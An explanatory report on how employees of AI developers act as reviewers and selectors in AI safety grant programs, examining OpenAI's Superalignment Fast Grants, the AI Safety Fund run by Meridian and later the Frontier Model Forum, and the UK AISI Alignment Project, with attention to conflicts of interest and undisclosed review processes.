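# Company employees as reviewers and selectors in AI safety grant programs funded by AI developers

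## What are developer-funded safety grants, and where in them can company staff decide?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. AI alignment is the part of the field concerned with getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, funds alignment research. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it describes the aim as AI that does what people mean it to do, causes no harmful side effects, and stays under human control. Some of the research concerns systems that nobody has built yet, because methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones.

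Much AI safety research happens inside developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Developers also fund safety research by universities, nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers. The people who choose the recipients may work for the company providing the money.

### Four research approaches

Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, but those judgements become unreliable once a model can do things the human judge cannot follow. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization imitate this situation by training a large model on labels from a smaller, weaker one, then measuring how far the large model outperforms its supervisor.

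Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. In its launch post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI named an "AI lie detector" as one goal. This tool would use a model's internal workings to tell when its output is dishonest.

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. OpenAI's example is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, far more than a person could reliably check for safety. A second model might point the human checker to the suspicious parts.

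Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Some test the model alone, while others compare people working with and without it. In red teaming, a related practice, testers deliberately probe a system for harmful behaviour. These tests can reveal problems with a product that a company already sells, so its employees have a stake in the results that they would rarely have in a theorem about training.

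### Why developers pay outsiders

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which accompanied a $7.5 million grant in February 2026, argued that developers are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. OpenAI also wanted "uncorrelated" work from outside, in case today's dominant methods stop working as models improve.

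Google DeepMind announced a joint call, worth up to $10 million, for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company wrote that no single lab could solve this problem alone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. In a joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), they called the fund an important part of meeting a pledge they had made at the White House that year to help third parties find and report weaknesses in their systems. Companies may also fund grants for good publicity and an early look at people they might hire, but this is an inference from their incentives, and they do not list these motives.

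If, as OpenAI argues, the point of paying outsiders is to get ideas the company would not have had, its own staff are not the obvious people to choose among them, since they are likely to judge by the same standards that shaped the company's research. But they also know things that few outsiders do, such as how the newest models behave and which questions the company's own teams have already answered. The case for or against company reviewers depends largely on whether this knowledge outweighs that drawback.

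### How a grant differs from a contract or a job

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a federal agency must use a grant when its main aim is to support a public purpose, rather than to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit, and when it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. Agencies use contracts to buy things. The statute binds federal agencies, so OpenAI and Google can write other terms, but its two criteria, whom the work is for and how closely the funder is involved, apply well enough to a company's grants.

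Grants vary in how many conditions they carry. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the institute's grants as typically distinct from both contracts and unrestricted gifts, because they come with milestones, deliverables and monitoring. Some grants contain no cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own model-training service, so grantees do their research on the donor's product.

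An employee, by contrast, works under the employer's direction, and the employer usually owns the results. Fellowships fall between the two because they support a person for a fixed period. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Three arrangements for running a program

A donor is the company, foundation or person that pays for the grants, and it need not run the program. When a company does run the program, its staff can decide at every stage unless it brings in other people. For example, OpenAI ran Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program that took applications until February 2024.

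Alternatively, the company can give the money to a separate organisation that runs the calls for proposals, the review and the payments. The AI Safety Fund began this way, with the Meridian Institute in charge and experts from AI companies among its planned advisers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum, an industry body founded by the four donor companies, has managed the fund since then.

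In the third arrangement, a public body runs a program funded partly by companies. UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, which has backing from governments, philanthropies and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence the selection process.

Some programs are hard to classify. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, manages the operations of the multi-agent call that Google DeepMind announced. But under the call's rules, published on the Cooperative AI Foundation page *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applications go to "the parties jointly supporting this funding call" for consideration, and Google DeepMind is one of them. The organisers have not disclosed whether Google DeepMind employees read proposals, or how many do.

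### Reviewers, selectors and conflicts of interest

A reviewer reads and scores proposals. A selector, which can be a person or a body, makes the final choice of grantees and may or may not have scored proposals. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, says it separates these roles, with technical experts from inside and outside the agency evaluating proposals and a programme director selecting which to fund. Because the roles can be separate, a company could truthfully say that independent experts reviewed every proposal even if its own manager chose the grantees. A company could also have its engineers score proposals and let an outside board decide.

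A conflict of interest is a tie of money, employment, friendship or rivalry that could bias a reviewer's judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that the reviewer withdraws from the decision. If an Anthropic employee receives a proposal from her former supervisor to test Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, she can recuse herself because of their relationship, and the panel loses her for one proposal. Her employment is a harder conflict to manage because it arises with every proposal that bears on her company's products or a competitor's, which may be most proposals in a program about the safety of the newest models.

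### The stages of a grant round

Company employees who help to draft a round's list of topics favour some research over the rest before anyone reads a proposal. The organisers of the multi-agent call credit three recent papers as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which back the call. The first consideration they list for judging proposals is fit with the research agenda. Anyone can read the topics, but it is harder to establish who wrote them, and there is no record of researchers who didn't apply because their subject was missing.

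Eligibility rules are just as public, though funders rarely explain them. The AI Safety Fund would support only research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art general-purpose models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule excludes purely theoretical work on future systems and tests of unreleased models. Other rules limit who can apply. The Alignment Project required lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could take part but not lead, whereas OpenAI had a $150,000 fellowship for graduate students. A company employee who writes such rules can exclude a whole class of applicants without scoring any applications.

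The funder then either publishes a call for proposals, which sets out the topics, eligibility and criteria for an open competition, or invites particular researchers to apply for a solicited grant. In a solicited round, the employee who suggests names can matter more than any later reviewer, because only invited researchers can win. This decision is also among the least visible in the process. The AI Safety Fund gave its first round to solicited grantees, and the Frontier Model Forum did not explain in its announcement how they came to be invited.

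In an open call, most rejections can happen at the first screening. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The first screening therefore eliminated at least 87 per cent of applications, based on a short expression of interest, and the full assessment eliminated about 40 per cent of the rest. The institute's research sponsors, experts who later coached the shortlisted applicants, did the first quality review, and UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. A company employee with this job in any program could reject many proposals without the public or the applicants learning why, as could an outside expert. People who argue about who sits on the final panel tend to overlook that it may have little left to decide.

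Scoring comes next. The criteria are usually public, but the scores are not. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team. Under actionability, applicants should consider how their research fits industry or regulatory needs, and a reviewer from a developer would be well informed about this and have firm views on it. The multi-agent call lists eight considerations, including "philanthropic fit", which means whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem without help. An AI company employee may know the answer better than anyone, but may also have an interest in it.

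Scores seldom settle every decision, so a panel of reviewers or advisers often discusses the close cases. A company employee on the panel can influence the decision without outvoting anyone. If the other members have never worked with the newest models, they may defer when the employee calls an experiment impractical. This is an inference, since funders do not publish minutes of these meetings. Some funders control who sits on the panel. UK AISI kept its research sponsors off the final panel to prevent "advocacy bias", because a sponsor who had helped write a proposal might argue for it.

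The selector gives final approval, and outsiders see only the list of winners. Where several donors share a program, approval can also include deciding which donor pays for which project. In the Alignment Project, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. In the multi-agent call, the party that funds a project may add its own limitations to the award. Either rule would let a company choose which projects its money funds without controlling the whole competition, though the rules alone don't show that any company has done so.

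Grant terms also involve some decisions that people do not usually think of as selection. Schmidt Sciences normally funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, each renewed depending on progress, so whoever judges the progress report decides whether to choose the grantee again, without a public call. OpenAI asked its Fast Grants recipients to send a short email every quarter and publish their results, and it planned office hours with its own researchers. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against milestones. It lets recipients keep their intellectual property but takes a broad royalty-free licence to use it, and it settles any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder. Public money brings some standardisation, as the UK government's *Grant Agreements* guidance requires an agreement to set out the award's purpose, conditions, monitoring and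 payment schedule. UK AISI accordingly links to its standard agreement from the application page and warns that other funders may issue different terms. Individual agreements, in which a company employee might have negotiated something unusual, normally stay private.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence about these programs comes from the people who run them, in calls, answers to applicants' questions, launch posts, lists of grantees and the occasional annual report, such as the letter that Frontier Model Forum's executive director published in December 2025. A call is good evidence of the process a funder intended, but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. Announcements don't add much. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, also from December 2025, lists 11 recipients and their project titles, gives a total of more than $5 million and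 a count of over 100 proposals, and describes the selection only as "a rigorous review process". OpenAI credits 18 contributors on its Fast Grants launch post, but a credit does not show that the person reviewed anything.

Funders don't usually publish reviewers' names, scores or rejected proposals, so outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest or tell whether the selectors followed their reviewers. The missing rejections may be the biggest obstacle to measuring bias. If a program's funded projects look a lot like the donor's own research, company staff may have preferred familiar work, the call may have asked for it, or the applicants may have been people already doing that sort of research. The list of funded projects is consistent with all three explanations.

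## Who picks the grantees when an AI company runs the program itself?

OpenAI ran Superalignment Fast Grants without an outside administrator. It published plenty about the money and topics but very little about who chose the winners.

The program came out of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was announced in mid-2023 and worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the company pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the effort over four years.

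Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the team's first members, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the team was looking for a successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training models on people's ratings. He expected RLHF to fail on models that the raters could no longer follow. The grants paid outsiders to join the search.

### The call

OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opened the $10 million call on 14 December 2023. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

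XAGI Labs' *$1e7 for Superalignment* (2023), a digest of that day's AI news, traced the idea for OpenAI's program to Patrick Collison's Fast Grants, a 2020 program for COVID-19 research that aimed to answer applicants within 48 hours. OpenAI's version was slower but still quick by academic standards. Its FAQ told applicants to keep the main application short and to link to or attach anything longer. A researcher could join several applications. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time.

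OpenAI also hoped to pay the student fellows' computing money directly to them, so that the students rather than their universities would decide how to use it. Universities still added their own steps to the ordinary grants. The University of Technology Sydney had its research grants team submit every application, and it set an internal deadline nine days before OpenAI's.

The FAQ gave applicants their best hint of how OpenAI would judge them. "Concrete, clear, and concise wins the day," the company wrote, adding that people would stand out if they could crisply describe their background, their plan and why it mattered for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Applicants could not tell from this advice how much each part counted, or whether a conventional project from a famous lab would beat an unusual one from a newcomer.

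Whether a project seems important for AGI alignment also depends heavily on who reviews it. A mathematician and an engineer who trains large models might disagree about whether a proof about small networks matters, and a short application leaves little room to change either reviewer's mind.

### Whose money it was

OpenAI called the program a partnership with Schmidt, but its announcement did not say how much each side paid. Aschenbrenner wrote on his website that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support, also without giving a figure. Best of AI, a site that condenses technology news, summarised a TechCrunch report as saying that "a portion" of the money would come from Schmidt. An unsourced claim that he paid at least half also circulated online, but the documented evidence shows only that he paid some of the money.

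If Schmidt did pay half, OpenAI got to choose $10 million worth of research for $5 million. Paying half would also have given him the standing to question OpenAI's choices. He could have asked to see the shortlist, for example, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to refuse. It has not been disclosed whether Schmidt, or anyone who worked for him, took part in the selection.

Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, later started an AI safety program with the roles roughly reversed. Schmidt Sciences runs the program, and OpenAI gives the researchers access to its models.

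### Fifty winners out of 2,700

OpenAI funded only 50 of 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia, which announced that Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science there, had won $200,000. That acceptance rate of 1.9 per cent is about a quarter of the rate in the Alignment Project's first round. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) also put the rate below 2 per cent, but both universities probably got their figures from OpenAI, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

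If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on 50 awards, the average was $200,000, which is what Meng received. A single award at the advertised maximum of $2 million would have left an average of about $163,000 for the other 49. So most of the grants must have been near the bottom of the range, unless OpenAI went over its budget. Even if all 2,700 applicants had asked for only the $100,000 minimum, their requests would have totaled $270 million.

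With so many proposals for 50 places, the reviewers' taste probably matters a great deal. Suppose 2,400 of the proposals were weak enough for any competent reader to reject. Reviewers would still have to choose 50 of the remaining 300 good ones, and they would need some reason other than quality. They may well favor the questions they find most interesting. The figure of 300 is invented, but the problem exists for any plausible number.

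The two university announcements describe the planned research. Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, and to compare training data made by people with data made by AI. The Oxford team proposed to use interpretability methods. Its grant supports a doctoral student whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal, so at least one of the winning ideas came from someone early in their career, as OpenAI had hoped.

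For some recipients, it is harder to tell what the grant was for. In the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one author, identified by the initials RS, thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant but doesn't state its purpose.

A list compiled from these scattered mentions would be a poor sample of the fifty. University press offices like to announce an award with a 2 per cent acceptance rate, whereas an independent researcher may mention the grant only in a footnote. A count of topics among the visible winners would therefore mostly reflect the professors' work.

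### Who read the proposals

OpenAI did not name any reviewers in the announcement or the FAQ, or mention a panel or a rule for reviewers who knew an applicant. The program's main page had a section of "various fine print", which may have covered some of this.

The 18 contributors OpenAI credited on the launch post are the obvious candidates, but the credit alone doesn't show that they picked grantees. Aschenbrenner's remark that he made the program happen is better evidence about him, though he may not have chosen any grantees. Five of the 18, including Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever, also wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI's paper on the first topic in the call. The paper argued that such techniques "could serve as a key ingredient" in aligning superhuman models. If these five read proposals, some of those proposals extended their own work.

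Members of the team probably read at least the promising applications. They knew the subject and worked for OpenAI, which planned for its researchers to hold office hours with the winners and share a Slack workspace with them. It would be odd to ask people to advise fifty projects they hadn't helped choose. This is an inference, and OpenAI could have hired outside readers without saying so.

The workload is another basis for a guess. If all 18 contributors split the 2,700 proposals evenly, each would have 150. At ten minutes a proposal, with one reader for each, this is about 25 hours of work per person, which a busy team could fit into the four weeks OpenAI had promised. A more careful process might have two people each spend half an hour on every proposal. Each contributor would then need 150 hours, or nearly four full working weeks with no time for research. OpenAI could have started reading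 before the deadline, as the call was open for more than nine weeks, but applicants tend to submit at the end.

Either OpenAI used many more readers than the people it credited, or most proposals got a quick look from one person. The second is more likely, because nearly anyone faced with that many proposals would skim them all and then read a shortlist properly. Whoever did the skimming would then have made most of the decisions, as in the Alignment Project's first round.

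Conflicts of interest must have come up, because the field was small. "It's the same few people at the parties running the models," Aschenbrenner told Patel, referring to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reviewers in that circle would have known a fair number of the experienced applicants as friends, former colleagues or rivals. The appeal to newcomers helps a little, since a reviewer is less likely to have worked with someone from outside the field, but it doesn't address a reviewer's preference for certain topics.

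### After the team broke up

OpenAI planned to give applicants their answers by 17 March 2024, when the Superalignment team was still in place. It dissolved the team in May, after Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI may have missed its deadline. Oxford did not announce its grant until 13 November 2024, but this is weak evidence of a delay because universities often wait for contracts before announcing grants.

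The team was gone for most of the grant period. UTS told its researchers that project grants would run for one to two years, so a two-year grant that began in spring 2024 would have lasted until spring 2026. Nearly all of the quarterly progress emails would have arrived after the team had gone, and most of the office hours would have taken place then too, if OpenAI held them. OpenAI has not disclosed which employees took over the grants. Someone must have done so, because Oxford was still describing its project as future work six months after the team ended.

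The people most visibly tied to the program left early. Patel described Aschenbrenner as the first of the team to leave or be forced out. When he left, Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", The Next Web reported. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had decided not to keep its pledge on computing power.

When a company's research team is the funder, a grantee may keep receiving money after the people who understood why they had picked the project are gone, and a new manager may have no particular interest in it. An outside administrator can also close, as the Meridian Institute did, but it is unlikely to drop a subject because a product team needs the staff.

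OpenAI had said it hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. In April 2026 it announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, which it called a pilot program. The 2023 call had been about systems smarter than any person, but the new priority areas included safety evaluation, robustness, privacy-preserving methods, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents.

### Other awards that companies run themselves

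OpenAI's policy grants are a more recent example of a company choosing recipients itself. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out OpenAI's own policy ideas and invited responses by email. By 9 June the company had received more than 400, closed the inbox and begun "reviewing potential grant recipients". Its update does not identify the reviewers.

These grants are further from technical safety, but the conflict of interest is more obvious. An OpenAI employee who reviews an interpretability proposal may overrate it because it resembles her own research. If she reviews a proposal arguing that governments should tax or restrict her employer, she has a reason to dislike it that is unrelated to her research taste, though she is still free to recommend it.

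Other developers mix grants with placements. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes programs at Google and its DeepMind unit that put students and fellows on research teams for several months. It also describes academic partnerships, grants and residencies at Microsoft and Meta. The companies don't always label this work as alignment, so it is hard to say how much of it counts as safety funding.

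A placement is closer to a job than to a grant. The host team will work with the person for months, so it has an ordinary reason to want a say in who comes, and few people would object to that. It becomes a problem if the company counts such placements as support for independent research, because a student on its team is about as independent as an intern, working on the company's models under its supervision.

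OpenAI may be moving some of its grant-making out of the research teams. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of the organisation, advertised a specialist role, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. Program officers usually look for people to fund and manage the grants. A full-time officer would have more time for each proposal than a researcher who reads them between experiments, and would be less likely to have a competing paper. The officer would still work for an organisation with a stake in OpenAI's success, and the advertisement doesn't show how the foundation will choose grantees.

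### Speed, short forms and expert readers

Before he joined OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked at the Future Fund, a foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had a team of four and planned to give away billions of dollars. He told Patel that academics who would usually wait six months for an answer wrote to say how quick and straightforward the process was.

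He is not a neutral witness to his own program, but his account is believable, and it weakens the case for company reviewers. The Future Fund was quick because a few people could approve grants without asking a committee, and they did not need to work for an AI developer to do that. Speed is a good reason to keep the group of selectors small.

The Future Fund also showed what can go wrong when everything depends on one donor. Aschenbrenner, who was on its staff, says he fell out with Bankman-Fried after pointing out that some biosecurity grants Bankman-Fried liked for being "cool and flashy" were not cost-effective. He also says that when FTX collapsed in November 2022, the grantees were suddenly left with a giant problem. No one has reported OpenAI's grantees facing anything similar, but at either place, a staff member can object to a donor's favourite project only as long as he keeps his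 job.

The case for short forms is stronger. If each of the 2,700 applicants had spent ten more hours on a longer application, they would have used 27,000 hours in total, or more than thirteen years of full-time work, and 98 per cent of them would have received nothing. Each added question about risks or ethics seems like little work to the person who adds it, but every applicant has to answer it. Longer forms also put off the busiest people, who may be the ones a funder most wants. But again, an outside administrator can use a short form too.

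Inside knowledge is the one advantage of employee reviewers that an outside administrator can't easily match. An OpenAI researcher might recognise that a proposed experiment had already failed inside the company, and save a grantee a year. This knowledge is most useful for projects close to the company's own work. It is much less useful for the "uncorrelated" research that OpenAI said in 2026 it wanted from outside, because an employee has no inside knowledge of, say, economic theory. It also takes time to apply, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each proposal has little time to do so.

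OpenAI's later choices suggest that it saw some value in letting others pick the grantees. In 2026, it gave $7.5 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund whose topics included game theory and cryptography. If Schmidt paid more than a quarter of the Fast Grants money, OpenAI gave more to the Alignment Project than it had to its own program. OpenAI did not present the contribution as a judgment on the earlier grants, and it may just have had more money by then.

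A company can reasonably defend choosing grantees without an outside check on the grounds that the money was private and there might otherwise have been no grants. Fifty projects chosen by a biased reviewer may be better than none. This defence works well for most of the research areas OpenAI listed in 2023, because a poor choice among methods for supervising future models wastes some money but leaves the public no worse informed about current products. It works less well for "evals and testbeds", which were also on the list, because outsiders have less reason to trust an evaluation that finds no problems if the company's employees chose the evaluators.

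OpenAI could have allowed a check on its selections without slowing them down, by sending out its decisions in March and publishing the reviewers' names, the rule for recusals and the full list of grantees in April. Some reviewers would have minded being named, because rejected applicants do write to reviewers they can identify and, in a small field, also meet them at conferences. That is a reason to publish the names as a group, without saying who read which application.

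## How did the AI Safety Fund pick grantees through an outside administrator?

The companies that set up the AI Safety Fund (AISF) asked the Meridian Institute, a Colorado nonprofit, to run it. Meridian gave out one round of grants by invitation in 2024 and then opened three public calls. Meridian shut down before anyone announced the winners of those calls, and the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, made the awards. Neither organisation appears to have named anyone who scored a proposal.

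### What the donors planned

In the joint announcement that OpenAI published in October 2023, the donors said Meridian would be supported by an advisory committee of "independent external experts, experts from AI companies, and individuals with experience in grantmaking". They did not say how many seats each group would get, or whether the company experts would come from the donors' own staff. Some probably would, since few other companies were building the models in question. "Support" is also vague, and could mean anything from scoring every proposal to joining a strategy call twice a year.

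Before Meridian took over the program, the companies and their philanthropic partners had chosen its main subject, which was new ways to evaluate and red team models for dangerous capabilities. Most donors set a subject for their grants in this way.

A day later, Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described a rather close relationship, in which Meridian would work "in partnership with" the Forum and draw on the technical and operational expertise of its member companies. Meridian also wrote that the fund would set up an Advisory Board to guide its strategy and priorities. The joint announcement contains almost the same sentence, but there the board belongs to the Forum. Meridian may have swapped the names while shortening the text, in which case the committee was the only advisory body the fund ever planned.

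### What Meridian was good at

Meridian Institute had little obvious background in AI. *About Meridian* traces the institute's work to 1997, when five partners began working on conflicts over land, air and water. Meridian later added climate, farming, health, oceans and technology. Its staff were facilitators, strategists, project coordinators and finance people. It also acted as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money for new initiatives.

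These skills suit much of the job, which includes writing forms, answering applicants' questions, checking budgets and paying grantees. Staff who settle water disputes can probably also chair a difficult panel. But they could not easily judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of virology deserves half a million dollars. Meridian's staffing suggests that it needed technical advisers, and the donors employed many of the qualified people. This would explain why the plan had a place for company experts.

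Strictly speaking, the outside administrator was Meridian Prime. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile on a site that compiles US nonprofit data, describes it as a charity formed in 2022 and lists a $1 million grant for the AI Safety Fund from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. At least one donor's money therefore went to Meridian Prime and not to the Forum. This is a point in the arrangement's favour, because an administrator that holds the money is harder to overrule. The companies have not disclosed whether they paid in the same way or how much each gave.

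### Twelve invited grantees

The donors had promised a call for proposals "within the next few months", but Meridian began with solicited grants, which Frontier Model Forum announced in April 2024. The open call came on 18 November 2024, nearly thirteen months after the fund's launch. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*, the solicited round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

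The new fund could reasonably start by inviting applicants, because only a few groups can write a good test of whether a model helps people to work with dangerous viruses. Meridian's staff, the advisory committee, the philanthropists and the companies' researchers could all have suggested whom to invite. Company researchers probably suggested some of the names, since Meridian had said it would draw on their firms' expertise, but there is no direct evidence of this. If they did, Meridian chose grantees from a list that the donors had helped to write.

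When Meridian announced the invited grants, it also posted a form for researchers who wanted to comment on the research agenda or ask how to take part. The form came too late for outsiders to join that round.

An invitation in 2024 may also have helped grantees win funding in the later open round. Two of the fund's early grantees were SecureBio, which built a 322-question test of practical virology, and Nemesys Insights, which wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that both projects were complete. The open round had produced no awards by then, so the money almost certainly came from the invited round. Both organisations were later among the 11 winners of the open round. The open calls rewarded a track record, and completed work is a good reason to fund an organisation again, but only invited organisations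 could have already built a track record with this fund.

### Three open calls

The public competition began with two requests for proposals released on the same day, Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity. Applicants had nine weeks, until 20 January 2025. Meridian planned to fund eight to ten projects across the two subjects at $350,000 to $600,000 each, and more if the proposals were good enough. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which also covered the authentication of AI-generated media, followed on 16 December with a ceiling of $500,000 and a deadline of 31 January.

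All three calls had the same eight criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluators looked for |
|---|---|
| Impact | Potential to improve safety or security in the call's subject area, with results that people could use in real settings |
| Feasibility | A clear timeline with milestones, and a plan for likely problems |
| Relevance | Direct application to frontier models, and an account of existing research |
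| Peer review | A plan to get feedback from other researchers and have them validate the findings |
| Technical qualifications | The team's degrees, publications and record in the field |
| Ethics | Rules for handling sensitive data and dangerous discoveries, and for treating collaborators honestly |
| Equity | A contribution to equity and diversity in the research community |
| Accessibility | Open-source results, unless open access could cause harm or compromise privacy |

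"Peer review" in this table refers to what grantees would do with their own research, not to how Meridian reviewed the proposals.

Meridian gave no weights for its criteria, so applicants couldn't tell whether a weak answer on equity would outweigh a strong one on impact. Evaluators with different priorities could also have ranked the same proposals quite differently while following the rules. Meridian was open to teams without a track record if the project was especially promising and well scoped, and it suggested that they add named advisers.

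None of the eight criteria rewards originality, whereas UK AISI lists innovation among its five. The omission makes some sense for a fund that mainly wanted tests of current models, because a conventional test can be very useful if nobody has run it. But these criteria do little to help a company that pays outsiders for ideas it wouldn't have had itself. An evaluator who preferred familiar methods would rarely have had to justify that preference.

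The donors' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also had a small part in the eligibility rules. The November calls required projects to deal with frontier models, and Meridian linked to the Forum's definition of the term. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It's hard to see how the companies gain from this wording, which the Forum deliberately made broader than the current state of the art. The biosecurity call also admitted work on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules.

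The practical limits probably excluded more people than the definition did. The fund accepted academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities", but projects could last no more than a year. That schedule suited organisations with staff available, such as a nonprofit with engineers already on the payroll, whereas a professor may need months to recruit a student.

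Meridian also asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, so a good review could help a team even if the fund turned it down. Nobody has published a list of proposals that were funded this way.

### The missing names

Meridian referred in the calls to "our grant evaluators". Beyond this phrase, there are only two traces of who they might have been.

In its April 2024 update, Meridian said it would seek the Advisory Committee's guidance on further opportunities for sharing the funded research. This minor task is the only one publicly linked to the committee. Its members have not been disclosed, and it is unclear whether it scored proposals, advised on them or approved the awards. By then, Meridian may have formed the full committee that the donors promised, formed a smaller one, or still been looking for members.

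The other trace is a footer, apparently left by accident, on the pages of both November calls. It comes from a "draft AISF terms of reference" dated May 2024, whose title breaks off partway through the words "technical review". Terms of reference usually set out a group's purpose, members and powers. Someone at Meridian evidently drafted the document a month after the invited round was announced, then reused the file as a template. Meridian therefore probably planned to have a body of technical reviewers with written rules for the open calls, though the footer doesn't show that this body ever met. The date suggests that the invited round went ahead before the rules were final, unless Meridian was revising an older set.

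Meridian had corrected the footer by the December call.

### Independence on paper

Each call stated that the fund "is independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of the funders would not rule out an award. OpenAI's own Fast Grants announcement contained no such promise.

The promise is narrow, though. "Preclude" means that criticism would not disqualify a proposal, but an evaluator could still score it lower. The promise also covers only the applicant's opinions, not the research results. Someone paid to test whether the donors' models help hackers may have no views on the donors until the results come in. That person most needs to know whether a donor can delay or prevent publication, and the answer would be in the grant agreement.

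Applicants had to confirm that they could sign that agreement if they won. They also had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian linked to both documents on the fund's website, but neither text is readily available today.

This is a serious gap because the policy might settle the main question about company reviewers, which is whether a Microsoft employee, for example, could score a proposal to test a Microsoft model or a Google model. The calls mention the policy only as a condition that applicants had to meet. It may have excluded applicants with ties to the donors or to Meridian and had no rules for evaluators, or it may have covered both applicants and evaluators. Public science funders publish their rules for reviewers. The AISF published its policy at the time, which OpenAI did not do for Fast Grants.

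### Meridian closes

Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it was winding down, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for US nonprofits, and its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said it was "out of runway". It planned to lay off most of its staff, put its general counsel in charge, and transfer some projects to other organisations over the next four months, but it closed in July.

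Applicants to the open round had been waiting since January. By 13 June, the Forum was asking people to send questions to an AISF email address at its own domain.

Giving the fund to the Forum made practical sense. The Forum already knew the program, its founding members were among the donors, and more than 100 applicants needed an answer. A new nonprofit would have had to negotiate with eight donors, write new contracts and learn the subject, and some applicants might have given up in the meantime. The fund could also have gone to a philanthropic donor such as Schmidt Sciences, which runs its own grant programs, but no one has disclosed whether this option was considered.

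But the applicants had submitted their proposals on the understanding that the fund was independent of its funders. An earlier version of the fund's page, published by Frontier Model Forum, had also described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". The Forum, which now manages the fund, is legally separate from the companies that paid into it, but that is weak support for calling the fund independent of them. Four of the fund's eight original donors founded the Forum, and its members' fees pay for its work. It is also a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, although it says that it provides public benefits and doesn't lobby.

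### Who picked the eleven?

According to its annual report, the Forum awarded the open round in November 2025. It announced the winners on 11 December. The Forum has not disclosed who scored the proposals and when, or who gave the final approval.

More than three months passed between the last deadline and Meridian's closure notice, which was plenty of time to evaluate 100 or so proposals. If two people had each spent two hours on every proposal, that would have taken about 400 hours, or one week for ten evaluators. Meridian may well have had a ranked list by May, with the Forum spending the next six months moving the money and signing agreements. It's also possible that Meridian had to stop halfway, or that the Forum had its own experts read everything again.

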